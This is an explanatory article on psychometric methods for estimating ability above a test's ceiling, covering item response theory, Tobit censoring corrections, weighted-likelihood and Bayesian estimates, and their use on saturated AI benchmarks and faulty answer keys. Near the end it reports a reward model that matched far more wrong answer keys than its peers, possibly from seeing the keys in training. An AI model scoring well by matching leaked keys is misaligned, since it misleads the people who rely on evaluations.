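# Psychometric methods for estimating ability above a test's ceiling

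## What a test ceiling hides

A test ceiling is the level of ability above which a test's scores no longer usefully separate examinees. On a mathematics paper written for the average eleven-year-old, a pupil slightly ahead of the class and one who could pass an examination for sixteen-year-olds can both get full marks. Developers of artificial intelligence have the same problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks they use to compare systems, once the best systems answer nearly everything correctly. In both cases, a full mark shows that an examinee is strong but not how strong. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental attributes, has several remedies, based on a small body of theory about what can be inferred from an answer.

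A test's ceiling can be far below the top of the subject, so reaching it is different from mastering the subject. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) describes a computer-based mastery test as one that indicates whether someone has reached a specified level of competence, rather than the degree of their achievement. Such a test needs only a cut score, the lowest passing mark, and it works even if every strong pupil gets everything right. The ceiling becomes a problem when an examiner wants to know which of two passing pupils is more advanced, or how much either has learned since the last test.

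A test can also compress the top scores when few pupils reach the maximum. Coe (2025) analysed a commercial reading test that 1,254 ten- and eleven-year-olds took in 23 schools. Only six pupils got full marks, but the scores bunched towards the top, with a skewness of −0.9 (a symmetrical distribution has 0). To reproduce that shape in a simulation, Coe had to aim all 50 questions at the lower half of the ability range. Simulated pupils in the top quarter then had at least a 78% chance of answering each question correctly, but they seldom got all 50 right.

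Bunching of this kind does a good deal of harm to measures of progress, though little to a test's reliability or its correlations with other measures. When Coe compared the highest- and lowest-attaining classes, equal gains in learning looked 64% as large for the top class when measured in raw marks. A test can therefore lose much of its resolution at the top even when almost nobody scores full marks, so the number of perfect papers is a poor guide to where the ceiling lies.

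### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give an examinee's chance of success on an item, meaning one scored question or task, from the examinee's ability and the item's properties. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, dates it from a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley of the University of Edinburgh. Ability, written θ (theta), can't be observed directly, so the analyst infers it from a pattern of answers, on a scale whose zero point is set by convention. An item's difficulty, written b, is the point on the same scale where an examinee has an even chance of getting the item right.

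The usual unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Even odds give a logit of 0, and three successes for every failure give about 1.1. In the simplest model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in the 1960s, the logit is just ability minus difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is then

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. An examinee one logit above an item succeeds on it 73% of the time, two logits above 88%, and four logits above 98%. Each further logit multiplies the odds by the same 2.718, but the probability has less and less room to rise.

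Real items also differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The two-parameter logistic model adds a number a for this:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The Rasch model is the special case in which a equals 1 for every item. Baker pushes discrimination to its limit with an imaginary item at θ = 1.5 that everyone below that point fails and everyone above it passes. Such an item would be ideal for sorting people around 1.5, and it would make no distinction at all among those who pass. (For multiple-choice items Baker gives a third model with a floor for lucky guesses. It lifts the bottom of the curve and leaves the top at 1.)

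Test information measures how precisely a test estimates ability at a given level. Under these two models, each item contributes a²P(1 − P) to the total, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that total. P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when the examinee has an even chance of answering correctly and shrinks towards zero as success becomes certain, so very easy items add little information. Baker's example of a five-item test, with difficulties from −1 to 1, has information of 2.383 at θ = 0 but only 0.159 at θ = 3, so its standard error grows from 0.65 to about 2.5 logits.

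### Fifty easy items

Suppose a test has 50 items, all of difficulty 0, that follow the Rasch model, and that responses to different items are independent at any given ability. If an examinee has probability P of answering each item correctly, the expected score is 50P and the probability of a perfect score is P⁵⁰.

| Ability (θ) | Chance on each item | Expected score | Chance of a perfect score | Test information | Standard error (logits) |
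|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0 | practically 0 | 12.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 36.6 | practically 0 | 9.83 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 44.0 | 0.2% | 5.25 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 47.6 | 9% | 2.26 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 49.1 | 40% | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 49.7 | 71% | 0.33 | 1.73 |

An increase in ability from θ = 0 to θ = 1 is worth nearly twelve marks, while the same increase from 4 to 5 is worth about half a mark. The test therefore ranks examinees much less reliably at the higher level. If two examinees at 0 and 1 sit the test, the abler one scores higher about 99% of the time. If they are at 4 and 5, the abler one scores higher only about 48% of the time. They tie in 38% of cases, and the weaker one scores higher in about 13%.

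The standard error at θ = 4 is 1 divided by the square root of 50 × 0.982 × 0.018 (about 0.88), or about 1.06 logits. A band of two standard errors either side runs from roughly 1.9 to 6.1. Even this band is optimistic, because the formula is an approximation that works well when examinees get a fair number of items wrong, and here two in five would get none wrong.

An examiner would need about 700 items of the same kind to measure someone at θ = 4 as precisely as these 50 measure someone at θ = 0. Fifty items of difficulty 4 would do equally well, which is the argument for giving gifted pupils harder tests. More discriminating items of the same difficulty are no substitute for harder ones. Raising the discrimination of all 50 items from 1 to 2 halves the standard error at θ = 0, to 0.14, but raises it to about 3.9 at θ = 4, because almost everyone at that level then answers every item correctly.

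### Saturated AI benchmarks

An AI benchmark is structured much like this test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes it as a set of tasks and a protocol for evaluating what a system does with them. The resulting score reduces that behaviour to one number. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the system's choices with an answer key. For coding tasks, it runs the system's code against unit tests, which check whether the code behaves as it should. For open-ended answers, another language model often acts as judge. The most common headline figure is accuracy, the percentage of items the system got right, which is equivalent to the raw score on a school test. If the answer key has faults, the highest attainable accuracy may be below 100%.

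A benchmark is saturated when the strongest systems all score near the highest attainable score. A benchmark that is saturated for the leading systems may still rank weaker ones well. Saturation is different from reaching human level, because two systems can both beat the human average and still get clearly different scores.

Estimates of how common saturation is depend on how it is detected. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the ceiling. If the top systems are indistinguishable but score well short of the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, since it may still distinguish better systems. They applied an index to 60 text benchmarks, most of which came from evaluation reports that major developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025.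 The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark divided by the standard error of that gap. It is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. They counted 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to show whether secrecy helps.

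For example, the five best systems in the data scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the index came to 0.92. If the problems were all equally difficult, that one-point gap would correspond to about 0.8 logits, the same distance that separates a score of 50% from one of 69%. But the best system missed four problems and the worst of the five missed nine, which is too few errors to tell whether the systems really differ by that much.

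LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to keep its questions out of training data, scored higher still on the index, at 0.99, yet its leading systems got only about 79%. The index uses the best score achieved so far in place of the ceiling, so it measures how closely the top systems bunch together, however high or low their scores are. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation. On the 50-item test, an examinee who gets 79% right is at about θ = 1.3, where the test still measures well. Bunching at that level suggests that the systems are about equally able or that their scores are noisy, and a harder test might not separate them any better. The figure of 29 therefore includes some benchmarks that have hit a ceiling and some that have not.

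It also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues treat noise. They compute the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of items, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. MATH-500 therefore counts as having about 22 items. With the ordinary standard error for 500 items, the same five scores would give an index of about 0.14, in the band they label low, even though the gap would still fall short of conventional statistical significance. When they checked this setting, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92) but only 18% stayed in the same band, so the ranking deserves more trust than the count. Their finding that larger benchmarks saturate less is also partly a result of this method, because more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap.

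### From a lower bound to an estimate

A perfect score is evidence against low ability, but it sets no upper limit on how high ability might be. On the 50-item test, the chance of a perfect score is 9% at θ = 3, 40% at θ = 4 and 71% at θ = 5, and it approaches 100% as θ increases further. Any proposed ability therefore fits a perfect score less well than a higher one would. Maximum likelihood, the standard estimation method, selects the ability that makes the observed answers most probable, so it produces no finite estimate for a perfect score. Briggs shows this with a two-item test in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*.

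A perfect score is evidence of a minimum ability. An examinee below about θ = 2.8 would get all 50 items right less than 5% of the time, so the examiner can be fairly confident that someone with a perfect score is at least that able. But the answers set no upper limit, and are consistent with a θ of 6 or 60.

To turn this lower bound into an estimate, an examiner has to add something that the 50 answers do not contain, such as an assumption about how ability varies among people like the examinee, a set of harder items, or a record of how the examinee arrived at the answers. The questions for each method are what it adds and why that addition should be trusted above the original test's ceiling. Older or more advanced examinees can often help answer the second question for pupils, but there may be no such examinees for the strongest AI systems.

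## Treating top scores as censored data

The easiest remedy for a ceiling is to keep the test and change how the analyst treats a full mark. A pupil with 40 out of 40 is recorded as scoring at least 40, rather than exactly 40. Statisticians call such a score censored. In medicine, survival time is censored when a patient is still alive at the end of a five-year study, because the patient will live at least that long. Completion time is censored in the same way when someone gives up on a task after eight hours.

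Censoring differs from truncation, in which the high scorers are missing from the data. An analyst who deletes every full mark turns censored data into truncated data and loses the only thing the test established about those pupils, that they reached its ceiling. Liu and Wang (2020), in *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects*, calculate the bias for a normal population with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and 20% of its members at the ceiling. Taking the full marks at face value lowers the mean to −0.11 and the variance to 0.69. Deleting them lowers the mean to −0.35 and the variance to 0.58.

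Real tests also compress scores below the maximum, and a correction for censoring doesn't address this. It assumes that scores measure ability accurately up to the limit and not at all beyond it. On the 50-item test in the previous section, each step up in ability added fewer marks than the one before, even at levels where at least nine in ten examinees fall short of full marks. On Coe's reading test, a correction for censoring would have changed how the six perfect scores counted but left all the others unchanged, including those that bunched near the top.

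### The Tobit model

The usual correction is the Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin published in 1958. It starts from a true score y* that has no upper limit:

y* = βx + e

Here x stands for what the analyst knows about a pupil, such as age or school, β for the effect of those characteristics, and e for the remaining variation, which is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The recorded score y equals y* when y* is below the limit c, and equals c otherwise.

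The analyst then looks for the values of β and σ that make the recorded scores most probable. The quantity to maximise, the log-likelihood, has one part for scores below the limit and another for scores at it:

ln L = Σ(y < c) ln[φ((y − βx)/σ)/σ] + Σ(y = c) ln[1 − Φ((c − βx)/σ)]

In this formula, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. A pupil below the limit contributes the height of the curve at the recorded score, as in ordinary regression. A pupil at the limit contributes the area under the curve beyond the limit, which is the probability of a true score of c or more.

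Suppose the median on a 40-mark test is 30 and 20% of pupils get full marks. If the underlying scores are normally distributed, the top 20% lie more than 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. The ten marks between 30 and 40 therefore equal 0.84 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 11.9 marks. The average for the top 20% of a normal curve is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the area beyond it, 0.280/0.20, or 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. This gives an estimated average of 46.6 marks for the pupils who got full marks.

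The figure of 46.6 describes the pupils with full marks as a group. Under the same curve, nine in ten of them would have true scores between about 40.4 and 57.6, and the analyst can't tell where in that range each pupil falls. Two pupils with full marks and the same background get the same estimate.

The extra 6.6 marks also depend entirely on assuming a normal curve. In the table below, the lower 80% of the population is unchanged and 20% are still at the limit. Only the shape of the distribution above the limit differs, and all three shapes join the lower part at the same height.

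| Shape above the limit | Mean of those at the limit (standard deviations) | Level that one in 20 of them exceeds | Mean in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.40 | 2.33 | 46.6 |
| Exponential | 1.56 | 2.98 | 48.5 |
| Power law | 2.27 | 5.80 | 57.0 |

In the power-law case, the chance of exceeding a level far above the limit falls with the square of the distance. The three populations would produce exactly the same scores on this test. Testing a million more pupils wouldn't help an analyst choose between them, because they differ only above the test's limit.

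### How the correction has performed

Ceilings are especially troublesome in studies of growth, because more people reach the limit each time they take the test. *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) simulated 200 people who took a test five times and whose average true score rose in a straight line from 7.5 to 12.5. The simulation was repeated 500 times, with scores capped at 15, 14 or 13, which left 18%, 29% or 43% of people at the limit on the last test. The true average gain was 5, but an ordinary growth model estimated it as 4.75, 4.52 and 4.16, respectively.

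The caps also created false patterns. Steady growth seemed to level off. A standard statistical test correctly selected a straight line over a curve 95% of the time without a cap, but never did under the lowest cap. People who started high also appeared to improve less. The estimated correlation between starting level and gain was −0.60, although the true correlation was 0. A Tobit version of the growth model recovered a gain of 5.00 under all three caps and a correlation within 0.03 of zero.

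Wang and colleagues then analyzed real data from 608 adults who tried to recall a list of 12 words over four trials. By the last trial, 44% of those under 40 had the maximum score, compared with 16% of those aged 60 and over. Under the ordinary model, the youngest of the three age groups had the smallest estimated gain (3.57 words, compared with 3.81 for the oldest). Under the Tobit model, it had the largest (4.30, compared with 3.96). Neither ordering is secure, because the gaps between groups are less than two standard errors in both analyses. A more convincing difference is that the ordinary model showed a clear tendency for the youngest adults with higher initial scores to improve less, and this tendency almost disappeared under the Tobit model.

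The simulation favored the Tobit model because the true scores came from the same normal distribution that the model assumes. McBee (2010), in *Modeling Outcomes With Floor or Ceiling Effects*, introduced the method to researchers on gifted education with the same sort of simulation, in which the model also recovered the original estimates.

Hujar (2022), in *Combatting Ceiling Effects*, ran a harder check using real pupils' scores from MAP Growth, an adaptive American test that can include questions from above a pupil's grade. Hujar followed more than 600,000 pupils over three years, cut their scores off at a ceiling derived from North Carolina's ordinary grade-level tests, and checked whether a Tobit model could recover the growth shown by the full scores. No pupil below the 95th percentile reached the artificial ceiling, so those scores needed no correction. For pupils at or above the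 95th percentile, the Tobit estimates were close to the uncensored ones. They were less close for pupils at or above the 98th, because more of those pupils' scores were at the ceiling.

When Hujar applied the model to North Carolina's own tests, the growth estimates for high-ability pupils rose. Those pupils had no scores from a harder test for comparison, so the result can't show whether the increase was the right size.

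Schools and governments also use test scores to estimate teachers' value-added, meaning how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress after allowing for their starting points. In *Value Added to What?*, Koedel and Betts (2010) simulated ceilings of varying severity and found that a wide range of them had little effect on these estimates. The rankings of teachers changed significantly only when the ceiling resembled that of a minimum-competency test, which most pupils are meant to pass. According to Hujar, that was also when a Tobit model helped them most.

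One plausible reason is that a mild ceiling affects only a few pupils in a mixed class. It would have more effect on the estimate for a teacher whose whole class scores near the maximum. Resch and Isenberg (2014) studied a large urban district in *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?* and, according to Hujar, found that a low ceiling pulled the estimates for teachers of high-ability pupils towards the middle.

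A ceiling distorts comparisons between groups mainly when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. Liu and Wang simulated two groups of 200 with the same true mean, one with a standard deviation 1.5 times the other's, and set the ceiling so that 20% of the narrower group reached it. The ceiling lowers the recorded mean by about 0.11 in the narrower group and 0.27 in the wider group, so the recorded means differ even though the true means are equal. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, should have found a difference in about 5% of the simulations. It found one in 33% when Liu and Wang treated full marks as exact scores and in 93% when they deleted them. Ordinary Tobit regression still gave 11%, because it assumes the same spread in both groups. Liu and Wang's own correction, which estimates each group's mean and variance separately, reduced the rate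 to 2.6%. Analysis of variance, which compares three or more groups, showed the same pattern.

With equal spreads, the false-alarm rate stayed near 5% even without a correction, and a true difference of half a standard deviation came out only about 6% too small. The error was small partly because a ceiling shrinks both the gap between the means and the spread of the scores, and the standardised difference divides one by the other. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated a gain of the same size between two sittings of a test, and the raw gain came out about 28% too small. An analyst who only wants to know which group did better may be able to ignore a ceiling that would badly distort a measure of progress.

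Wang and Li also give an example in which the correction changes the conclusion. They compared two sessions of the word-recall test for 96 adults aged 19 to 30, of whom 33% got the maximum score in the first session and 42% in the second. The estimated gain was 0.18 words (p = 0.094) in the ordinary analysis and 0.38 words (p = 0.045) in the Tobit analysis, so only the Tobit result was significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold. More than half of the corrected gain comes from the assumed shape of the distribution above 12 words.

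That assumption can fail in practice. When Liu and Wang drew scores from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, both ordinary Tobit regression and their own correction performed poorly. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study with an example from joint-replacement patients, found that multilevel Tobit models recovered the true effects only under specific assumptions. It recommends choosing an instrument without a ceiling where possible.

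### Saturated AI scores

To apply the Tobit model to a saturated benchmark, an analyst would collect scores from many AI systems, mark the top ones as censored, and assume a normal curve to fill in the distribution above the ceiling. For pupils, an examiner can at least partly check this assumption, because a school year group is a large population that exists independently of the analysis, and some of its members can take a harder test that shows what the upper tail looks like.

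AI systems have no comparable population. A fairly small number of developers build them, often as successive versions of one design, and decide which to release. The analyst decides which of those to include, and that choice affects the estimate. Suppose 50 systems follow a normal curve and ten of them are at the limit. The correction puts those ten, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the limit (1.40 minus 0.84). Now add 50 older systems that are equally varied but two standard deviations weaker on average. A normal curve with the mean and spread of all 100 puts the top systems about 0.66 of the original standard deviations above the limit. Adding the older systems therefore raises the top systems' estimated distance above the limit by nearly a fifth, without any new data on the top systems.

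Wang and colleagues point out that the model also requires a known limit. A school test has a maximum mark, but the limit of a benchmark with a faulty answer key is uncertain. The best MATH-500 score that Akhtar and colleagues analysed was just under 100%, so with the limit at 100%, none of the scores would count as censored and the Tobit model would reduce to ordinary regression. The analyst could set the limit at 98%, much as Hujar tried a limit at the 95th percentile for the North Carolina tests to allow for measurement error near the top. The results would then depend partly on that choice.

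Censoring is more useful for fitting a trend, where the analyst can enter saturated scores as lower bounds. Suppose the best systems of five successive years score 0, 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5 on a scale whose limit is 2.5. A straight line fitted to those scores rises by 0.65 a year, and progress seems to slow. If the analyst reads the last two scores as "at least 2.5", a line that rises by 1 a year passes through the first three scores and lies above both bounds. The slowdown may be an artefact of the ceiling, like the false levelling-off in the simulation by Wang and colleagues. Deleting the saturated systems is risky because, when systems of the same date vary, the only recent ones left are those that happened to score below the limit.

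However, lower bounds don't show how fast progress continued. The line's value of 4 for the fifth system is an extrapolation from the first three years. A curve that bent upwards after the third year and reached 10 by the fifth would fit all five scores just as well.

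## Ability estimates from a perfect or near-perfect score

A correction for censoring estimates an average for everyone at the ceiling, without using their answers to individual items. Item response theory estimates each examinee's ability from their answers and the difficulty of each item, but its standard method, maximum likelihood, gives no finite estimate for a perfect score.

On the 50-item test, the likelihood of a perfect score at ability θ is P(θ)⁵⁰. The slope of its logarithm is 50(1 − P(θ)), which is also the expected number of wrong answers at that ability. A maximum likelihood estimate requires this slope to be zero. The slope is about 6 at θ = 2, 0.9 at θ = 4 and 0.12 at θ = 6, but it never reaches zero because even a very able examinee has some chance of making a mistake. A perfect score therefore has no finite estimate, while the estimate for 49 out of 50 is ln(49/1), or about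 3.9.

Briggs estimated ability from 1,500 pupils' answers to 31 items on a Colorado state mathematics test. Two pupils answered every item correctly, and the software returned "Inf", an infinite estimate, for both. An infinite estimate can't be averaged with other pupils' scores, so psychometricians have developed several ways to replace it with a finite one.

### Warm's weighted likelihood

Maximum likelihood has a milder fault that affects other scores too. On a short test, its estimates tend to be too extreme, so it overestimates strong examinees' ability on average. To correct this, Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, proposed multiplying the likelihood by a weight before maximizing it. In the Rasch model, the weight is the square root of the test information, which pulls the estimate back towards abilities the test measures well.

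When all n items have difficulty 0, the result is simple. As the makers of dexter (2020), a software package for analysing tests, show, the weight has the same effect as adding half a right answer and half a wrong answer to the examinee's record. For x correct answers, the estimate is

θ = ln[(x + ½) / (n − x + ½)]

and for a perfect score this becomes ln(2n + 1). That is 4.6 for 50 items, 5.3 for 100 and 6.9 for 500. The examinee has made no mistakes in any of these cases, so the imaginary half-mistake and the length of the test determine the number between them.

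Magis and Verhelst (2016), in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability*, proved that Warm's method gives a finite estimate for any set of items and answers. This is convenient for software, but it means that a finite estimate is not evidence that the test was hard enough to measure the examinee's ability.

The evidence that Warm's method works comes mostly from abilities within a test's range. Laurencelle and Germain (2011), in *Les estimateurs de capacité dans la théorie des réponses aux items*, simulated 710,000 sets of answers for each of three test lengths and found Warm's estimates almost free of bias. But the item difficulties and true abilities both ranged from −3.5 to 3.5, so no simulated examinee was above the hardest item. Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, calculated the expected estimates exactly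 for a 25-item test and also found that the correction worked. For a perfect score, however, Linacre used the ability that corresponds to 24.7 marks instead of Warm's formula.

On the 50-item test, the estimate can't exceed 4.6. Its expected value is 3.8 for an examinee at θ = 4, which is tolerable, and 4.5 for one at θ = 6. Above θ = 6, the error grows by nearly one logit for each additional logit of ability.

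### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimate combines the examinee's answers with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each ability level was before the test. The usual prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which represents ability in the examinee's year group. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood to get the posterior distribution, then reports its mode (the peak) or its mean.

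For a perfect score on the 50-item test and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the peak is where

50(1 − P(θ)) = θ / s²

The left side is the upward pull of the answers, which weakens as θ rises, while the right side is the downward pull of the prior, which strengthens. They balance at about 2.8 when s is 1, about 3.9 when s is 2, and 5.4 when s is 5, and the estimate keeps rising as the prior gets wider. Raising the prior's mean also raises the estimate. If the pupil comes from a selective school where the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is still 1, the estimate is 3.1.

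The answers alone support a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 2.8, so the most probable ability under the standard prior is right at the bottom of the range consistent with the answers. With 100 items, the most probable ability is 3.4 and the lower bound is 3.5. A pupil with an ability of 3.4 would get a perfect score only about 3% of the time. That estimate is reasonable if the pupil is a random member of the year group, because abilities above 3 are so rare there that a slightly weaker pupil is more likely to have been lucky. It's a poor estimate for a pupil whom a teacher picked out as exceptional.

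This pull towards the prior's mean, known as shrinkage, weakens as the test gets longer. In simulations by Laurencelle and Germain, examinees with a true ability of 3 got an average posterior mode of 1.62 on 11 items, 2.28 on 31 and 2.72 on 101. The Bayesian estimates had smaller errors than Warm's for examinees within about 1.6 logits of the mean, where most people are, and larger errors further out. Laurencelle and Germain object that a test is meant to locate one individual, and that tying the estimate to an assumed population defeats that purpose. They recommend Warm's method.

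Warm noted that two groups with different ability distributions would need different priors for the same test, whereas Warm's weight depends only on the test. The drawback is that a group taking two different tests gets two different weights. For a perfect scorer, using Warm's weight instead of a prior replaces an estimate that depends heavily on an assumed population with one that depends entirely on the test.

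### Extreme-score adjustments

Analysts who use the Rasch model often prefer a simpler method. Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, lists eight. The most common one subtracts a fraction of a mark from a perfect score and estimates ability from the reduced score. Winsteps, a Rasch-analysis program, uses this type of adjustment. Other methods add an increment to the ability estimate for a score one mark below perfect, or find the ability at which the probability of a perfect score is 50%.

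The table applies several of these rules to tests of 50 and 100 items, all of difficulty 0, alongside the estimates above.

| Rule for a perfect score | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | infinite |
| Posterior mode, prior standard deviation 1 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Posterior mode, prior standard deviation 2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Ability at which a perfect score has a 50% chance | 4.3 | 5.0 |
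| Warm's weighted likelihood | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Half a mark off | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Next score down, plus its squared standard error | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| A third of a mark off | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Next score down, plus 1.65 standard errors | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| *One-sided 95% lower bound, for comparison* | *2.8* | *3.5* |

Wright calls most of the difference between the approaches "hair-splitting". He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a perfect score should be at least one logit above the next score down, and that a gap of more than 1.2 logits needs a convincing justification. The half-mark rule falls short of this minimum, since it puts 50 out of 50 only 0.7 logits above 49. Taking off a third of a mark instead widens the gap to 1.1 logits.

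All eight approaches rest on the same argument, which Wright states openly. An examiner wouldn't have given someone the test without thinking it suited them, so a perfect scorer is probably only just beyond its range. This is plausible for a pupil whose teacher chose the test. It's much less plausible for an AI system, because developers keep running old benchmarks long after their systems have outgrown them, partly to compare new scores with old ones.

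### Inside and outside the range of the items

Suppose the examiner adds ten items of difficulty 4 to the 50-item test, and an examinee gets all 50 easy items and six of the hard ones right. Maximum likelihood then gives a finite estimate of about 4.6, with a standard error of 0.6. This happens to match Warm's estimate for a perfect score on the easy items alone, but it is better supported, because the six correct answers are evidence against a much lower ability and the four errors are evidence against a much higher one. Someone at θ = 8 would get each hard item right 98% of the time and would almost never miss four out of ten.

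This is interpolation, because the examinee's level lies among items that other people have answered with mixed success, so the examiner knows how hard they are. With a perfect score, the analyst has to extrapolate past the hardest item, and none of the rules in the table can supply the information that failed items would have given.

A high score with a few errors gives a finite ability estimate, but the estimate depends on the exact shape of the model's curve far from the items' difficulty. Psychometricians sometimes replace the logistic curve with the normal ogive, which is based on the normal distribution. With suitable scaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point in the chance of success, so ordinary test data barely distinguish them. But a 99% success rate on items of difficulty 0 implies an ability (θ) of 4.6 on the logistic curve and 4.0 on the ogive,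 and a 99.9% rate implies 6.9 and 5.3. An AI system can attempt the same questions thousands of times, so an analyst can measure its error rate on them far more precisely than a pupil's, but the extra precision doesn't show which curve to use to convert that error rate into an ability estimate.

### Guessing and slips

So far the chance of success has run from 0 to 1. On a real test, weak examinees sometimes guess correctly and strong ones sometimes slip. The four-parameter model allows for both:

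P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The lower limit c is the chance of a correct answer for someone with no relevant ability, often about 0.25 on a question with four options. The upper limit d is the chance for someone of unlimited ability. Setting d to 1 gives the three-parameter model, which accounts for guessing but not for careless mistakes.

Guessing makes a modest difference to estimates from top scores. If the 50 items each have four options, the 95% lower bound for a perfect score falls from 2.8 to 2.5. Slips make a larger difference. Suppose even the most able examinee slips on 2% of items, so that d is 0.98 and, with no guessing, the highest expected score is 49. Someone with 48 correct answers then gets an estimate of 3.9, compared with 3.2 under the Rasch model. Allowing for slips is fairer to able examinees, but it lowers the ceiling by one mark, because a score of 49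 no longer gives a finite estimate.

Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, introduced the fourth parameter and tried it on four sets of test data. It improved the fit in only two of them and generally left pupils' ability estimates unchanged. This result is not very surprising for tests on which most pupils get many items wrong, because the upper limit mainly affects the few pupils near full marks.

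The upper limit is also hard to estimate. The Winsteps manual, in *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes*, warns that the estimates may be poor when few data come from the extremes, and notes that many analysts choose the values themselves. To estimate how often a person of unlimited ability would slip on an item, an examiner needs test-takers whose ability is far above the item's difficulty. University students could fill this role for a primary-school test, but no comparable group exists for a test aimed at the strongest AI systems.

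### Faulty answer keys

Wrong answer keys also limit the ability estimate. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, all its items have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and a system answers every question correctly. It scores 98%, and a two-parameter model fitted as if every key were correct gives θ = 3.9. A system ten logits better would get the same score, and a system can exceed 98% only by giving wrong answers that happen to match the wrong keys. With 500 items the standard error would be only 0.32, and a longer benchmark with the same share of wrong keys would reduce it further without correcting the estimate. Fitting a curve to whole-benchmark scores doesn't avoid the problem.

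Such errors are often mundane. One question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the key lists 150. In a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, 240 isn't among the options.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the upper limit of each item's curve to find wrong answer keys. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability from items on which the results roughly agreed with the overall ranking. They then fitted each item's curve twice, first with the upper limit forced to 1 and then with it forced to 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

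The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those Land and Bikel fitted. Excluding items with more than one defensible answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. Of all 874, 81% were mislabelled or debatable, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Most of these verdicts came from another language model, GPT-5.4, which assessed other models' arguments for and against each answer key. Land and Bikel also checked the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many of the faults but sometimes defended a key that was only debatable.

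A much simpler rule, counting how many of the ten most able models disagree with the answer key, reached 91.5% on the top 200. The main signal is therefore strong models' disagreement with the key, and the four-parameter model mostly refines it.

That signal is weakest near a ceiling. Before fitting, Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer. Most were items that all the models got right according to the key, and the data would not show whether the key itself was wrong. On 27 items, every model's answer differed from the key. Land and Bikel read these and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste. The method also needs a wide range of models. With 29 models instead of 114, precision among the top 100 items fell from 98% to 90%, and with seven it fell to 71%.

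The more serious limitation is that a very hard item can look like a faulty one. If weak models guess at random while strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer, the success rate falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel think this may explain why six items were flagged in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-checked, graduate-level science questions. They conclude that a flag should send an item to a human reviewer, not automatically change its answer key. Deleting every flagged item could remove questions that might separate the next generation of systems from this one.

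The faulty items helped expose a suspicious score. One reward model, a type of model that rates other models' answers, matched 78% of the keys that the method flagged on benchmarks of this type, while its peers matched 38%. Part of its score therefore came from matching incorrect keys. It may have seen the keys in training, or its makers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

### What repair does to the top of a ranking

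Faulty items lower the scores of strong systems more than those of weak ones, because a weak system would have missed many of them anyway. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which studies a test of word meanings in context, the last round of corrections raised the scores of leading language models by 1.7 to 3.8 points and those of older specialised systems by at most 0.7. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that the score of the best of 103 models on a set of difficult images rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the scoring also accepted corrected labels. About half of that model's original errors were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer.

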